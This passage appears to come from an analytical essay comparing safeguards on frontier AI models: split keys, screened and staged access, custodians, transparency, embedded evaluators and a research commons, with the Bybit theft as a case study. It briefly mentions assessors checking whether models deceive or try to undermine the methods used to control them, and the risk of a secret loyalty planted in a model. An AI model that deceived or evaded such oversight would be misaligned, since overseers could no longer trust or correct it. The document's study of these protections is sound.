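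The simplest way to spread control is to give each holder a separate key and program the system to act only when it receives enough valid signatures. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described another method, which divides a single key into pieces. To require two pieces, the key is set as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can use their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every height. To require three pieces, a parabola replaces the line.

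These methods protect only the actions they control. A server that runs a model normally has the usable weights in its memory, and an administrator who can read that memory can copy them without anyone's consent. The holders also have to be independent of one another. A chief executive who can dismiss three of the five and appoint replacements has full control. Similarly, both agencies that held the Clipper keys answered to the same president.

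### How Bybit's approvers were all deceived at once

On 21 February 2025, employees of Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, tried to move customers' money from an offline wallet to one connected to the internet. At least three people had to approve the transfer, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). They all approved what looked like a routine transaction, but it sent about $1.5 billion to thieves. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

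Everyone at Bybit who approved transfers used one supplier's website, Safe{Wallet}, so the thieves did not have to corrupt any approvers or steal their keys. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the thieves altered the site's code to display the expected transfer while sending the money elsewhere. The altered code acted only on Bybit's wallets, so Safe's other customers saw no sign of it.

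The attackers reached the website through one of the few Safe developers with high-level access. *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that on 4 February the developer downloaded a project disguised as a stock-market simulator, which infected their laptop. The attackers then avoided two-factor authentication by taking over the developer's open sessions on Safe's Amazon cloud account, and they kept to the developer's usual working hours.

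Safe said the developer had downloaded the project "likely via a social engineering attack". The same North Korean group had previously approached developers on Telegram and asked for help with a faulty project. The Wilson Center presents the deception as fact. But the attackers deleted their malware and the record of their commands, so it is unclear whether they used the same trick on Safe's developer.

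Bybit's approvers had a chance to catch the change, but an investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they signed without checking the full details on their own signing devices. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that approvers run a separate program on a separate secure computer and compare the transaction fingerprint it produces, byte by byte, with the one on the signing device. The Wilson Center says a mandatory delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to look again.

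A shared weakness can greatly increase the chance of misuse even if it accounts for little of each holder's risk. In the example with five holders, suppose a tenth of each person's 5% risk comes from something that would compromise them all at once, such as a supplier's website. The chance of misuse then rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%. Adding more holders who use the same website would not bring it below 0.5%.

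An AI company that requires three approvals for a new version should therefore make sure that the approvers don't all rely on one screen. Each could calculate the file's hash on a different machine and compare it with the hash of the version the company tested. Reproducible builds would allow a similar check on the programs released with the model. These precautions matter more for weights than for money, because copying stolen weights leaves no public record like the one for cryptocurrency transfers. That record allowed Bybit's chief executive to say within weeks that 77% of the stolen funds were still traceable and 3% were frozen.

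### Lending a model to chosen defenders

Besides using threshold approval to control what insiders do with a model, a developer can screen which outsiders may use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had access at that point.

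The chosen defenders found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Finding flaws is only useful if someone fixes them, and the report doesn't say how many have been fixed.

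In October Anthropic replaced its invitation list with a programme that has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware | Security teams, infrastructure operators, maintainers, researchers with a record of finding flaws |
| Red Team | Also authorised attacks on systems, to test them | Organisations only |
| Specialized | The fewest restrictions | A small group authorised to test power grids, flight systems and similar targets |

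Anthropic accepts individuals into the Defense tier, which should help volunteers who maintain important software alone. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the Specialized tier.

Screened access gives defenders a head start and lets the developer watch for misuse and cut off anyone responsible. It also creates more accounts for intruders to exploit, as the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview showed, and it doesn't prevent access from being withdrawn. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to its partners through its own service and three cloud companies' platforms, which would have helped if one platform had broken down. But using several platforms gives little protection against an order to the developer, as Fable 5's customers discovered in June.

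Giving access only to selected organisations can also make the developer more powerful. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company with access can find flaws that its competitors can't. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names may be justified, since a published list would help attackers choose targets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic favoured its own customers.

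### Releasing in stages

A developer can treat screened access as the first stage of a wider release. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the public a model of the same class, with added safeguards, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, but in the last stage it made the weights available for download. Releasing weights in stages gives defenders time, and the developer can cancel the remaining stages if early users find something alarming. Once the weights are public, the developer has no more control than if it had published everything on the first day.

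Some researchers want public bodies to decide how widely each AI model may be released. Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Anyone could download deliberately limited models meant for learning. Researchers and businesses could use stronger models, with stricter identity checks for more capable ones. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download their weights. An independent evaluation body would rate each model on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The model's highest rating would decide its tier, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling a powerful model educational.

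The autonomy rating is difficult to apply to open weights. Toh and Jain would rate a model closer to the top tier if it can work for long periods with authority to act. But this depends partly on the software around the model, and anyone who downloads a modest model can connect it to a program that lets it act for days. They acknowledge that tests of a released model are weak evidence about its modified versions, so an evaluator would have to rate what users could turn the model into.

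Toh and Jain also want an international body to set standards for access, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies adopt internet protocols voluntarily so that their machines can communicate, whereas a company that ignored an access tier could take customers from those that obeyed it.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also propose tiers in *Beyond the Binary*, with more openness for models that developers can show are safe. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licences don't solve this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. Tiers would therefore have to be enforced against every capable developer, including those in countries that don't want tiers.

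### Depositing copies with other organisations

None of these arrangements keeps a model available if its developer goes bankrupt or is ordered to shut it down, but depositing copies elsewhere could. Businesses already do this with ordinary software. A vendor leaves its source code with an escrow agent, a neutral company that hands the code to customers if the vendor fails.

Giving five custodians complete copies would make loss very unlikely, but any one of them could leak the model. At the earlier 5% risks, there would be a 23% chance of at least one leak. The developer could instead give each custodian an encrypted copy and one piece of the key, and require three pieces to unlock it. A thief would then have to compromise three custodians, and the model would become unavailable only if three failed. The chance of either three compromises or three failures would be about 0.12% each.

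This is a much better balance than five complete copies, but it lasts only until the custodians unlock the model, because whoever runs it then has the usable weights and can leak them. To make the model usable, the custodians also need enough chips to serve customers and people who know how to run it. They need a new deposit whenever the developer updates the model, or they will be left with an outdated version that nobody wants.

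The custodians would also have to be in different countries, because a government could order all the custodians in its own country to refuse. The developer would need to send the copies abroad before a crisis, and might need an export licence. Public bodies such as national laboratories or universities could act as custodians, and are less likely than companies to go bankrupt. But a government that controlled three of the five custodians could unlock the model for its own use, so no government should control more than two.

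### Being open about capabilities and decisions

People can object to a dangerous project only if they know about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company should not secretly build AI that matches the best people at every kind of intellectual work. If it did, only a few insiders could look for mistakes in how the company controlled the AI, and secrecy would make it easier for the company's leaders to seize power. A company could meet this objection without releasing weights, by telling the public what its internal systems can do and why it thinks they are safe.

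Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, agree that open science need not include weights, or even the main secrets that give one laboratory an advantage. They point out that although the designs of nuclear weapons were secret, independent scientists understood the weapons well enough to warn the public and challenge government policy. They think AI is in a worse position, because fewer and fewer people outside the companies understand how the best systems work.

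Such openness takes few resources and gives thieves little they can use. It can still help rivals, who may work faster once they know that something is possible. Its main weakness is that the public has to trust the company's account. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one.

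The difference became known because METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had read the private version. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

### Outside experts in the laboratory

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team much more access than before, similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or commercial rivals. Instead, outsiders would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

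Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, most of the METR staff who worked on an assessment under these terms judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Brinsa complains that the public "got the verdict without the evidence". This is a real loss, because other experts can't check METR's reasoning. But the public still learned something that Anthropic had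 been reluctant to say so plainly.

Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the team moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke its authority. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. METR's November report suggests that Gyges was too pessimistic about its willingness to contradict the company. His point about authority still stands, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop Anthropic from acting.

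Larger evaluators may have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page says that it and the consulting firm Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. The investment would help with METR's staff shortage, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's principle that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate.

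OpenAI took a more limited approach. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

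Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This could be as valuable as wider access, because readers can tell whether assessors found nothing wrong or weren't allowed to look.

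Embedded assessors are one of the few protections against an executive who wants to give a model a secret loyalty. The executive could end their access, but their sudden departure would alert the public if they were free to explain it. They add little risk that the weights will be stolen. If each of six assessors could copy the weights and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being tricked into doing so in a year, the total annual risk would rise by about 0.06 percentage points. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Embedded assessors also don't help customers who lose access to a model.

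### A shared research institution

Embedded assessors study what companies have already decided to build, but Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, wants independent researchers to be able to do frontier work themselves. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he proposes a research commons, an institution that would bring together scientists from many universities and companies. It would need enormous computing power, access to the best models, talented staff, and money from governments and philanthropists. He objects that a few companies now decide who may work on the most advanced AI, but he doesn't want "openness at all costs" and takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously.

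Konwinski takes the early internet as his example, where researchers kept the basic protocols open and let anyone build on them. But protocols are rules that cost almost nothing to copy, while he estimates the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He admits that even a well-funded commons wouldn't match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that having less would lead its researchers to ideas the companies overlook.

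The gap would also widen unless the budget grew quickly. At the growth rates Forethought cites, a commons that can afford a frontier model today could in two years pay for only about a sixth of a new one, though it could by then reproduce today's model cheaply. That would be enough to train independent experts and give customers a backup, but probably not enough to restrain a company with a much better model.

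Asawa and Gonzalez want similar institutions, and note that some of today's AI companies set out to be roughly this. Those companies needed so much money that they took on investors, and conflicts of interest followed. Asawa and Gonzalez think permanent support from governments, companies and philanthropists could prevent this from happening again. It might, but an institution that depends on a few large donors can lose its independence to them. It would be safer with several funders of similar size, none of which could close it alone.

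A commons that built a frontier model would also have to decide who could use it. Publishing the weights would bring all the risks of release, while withholding them would make the commons another organisation that controls a powerful technology, though one without shareholders.

### Who chooses the people who get in?

Under every arrangement short of release, somebody still decides who gets access. Asawa and Gonzalez object that even in outside evaluations, the laboratories choose who gets access, when, what they may study and how much of the result becomes public. Konwinski makes the same complaint about Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make."

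One reply is to let someone else make the decision. Toh and Jain would give it to public bodies that apply published criteria, and Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing. This removes the company's commercial motives but may introduce political ones. The US government now helps choose members of Anthropic's top tier, and in June it cut off Mythos 5's users.

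It would be safer to have several bodies decide. Suppose a gatekeeper wrongly refuses 20% of suitable applicants and wrongly admits 2% of dangerous ones. If three gatekeepers make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how many of them must agree:

| Rule for admission | Suitable applicants refused | Dangerous applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper decides | 20% | 2% |
| Any one of three agrees | 0.8% | 5.9% |
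| Two of three agree | 10.4% | 0.12% |
| All three agree | 48.8% | 0.0008% |

Requiring two of three reduces both kinds of mistake. It also prevents a company, a government or a standards body from excluding a critic on its own. The improvement would be smaller if all three relied on the same background check, for the same reason that Bybit's approvers failed together.

Rules for removing researchers may matter even more than rules for admitting them. A researcher who can lose access at any time has a reason to avoid offending the developer. Fixed terms, published grounds for removal and a right of appeal would reduce that pressure, and the developer could still suspend an account it caught being used to attack someone.

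Defenders of these schemes can also point out that some people still control access under open release. The developer decides which models to publish and when, and the owners of large data centres decide who can run them there. But once a model is published, nobody can take it back from a user the developer dislikes, and none of the other arrangements fully provides that protection.

Because each arrangement leaves some failures uncovered, a developer would need to combine several. The table compares each with a developer that guards its model alone:

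| Arrangement | Theft | Tampering | Withdrawal | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold approval | Helps, if administrators can't bypass it | Helps, if approvers check separately | No help | Helps, if one person can't replace the holders |
| Screened access | Slightly worse, with more accounts to steal | Little help | No help | May make the developer more powerful |
| Staged release of weights | No help until the last stage | Early users may notice | Helps after the last stage | Depends on who controls the stages |
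| Encrypted copies with custodians | Slightly worse | Keeps an older copy for comparison | Helps, if custodians in several countries can run it | Helps a little |
| Openness about capabilities and decisions | Little effect | Little help | No help | Helps, if the statements are honest |
| Embedded assessors | Slightly worse | May find it | No help | Can warn, but not stop it |
| Research commons | Adds another target | More experts can look | Helps, if it has its own model | Helps, if it stays near the frontier |
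| Open weights | Nothing left to steal in that model | Outsiders can test a fixed copy | Helps most | Helps, if rivals have enough chips |
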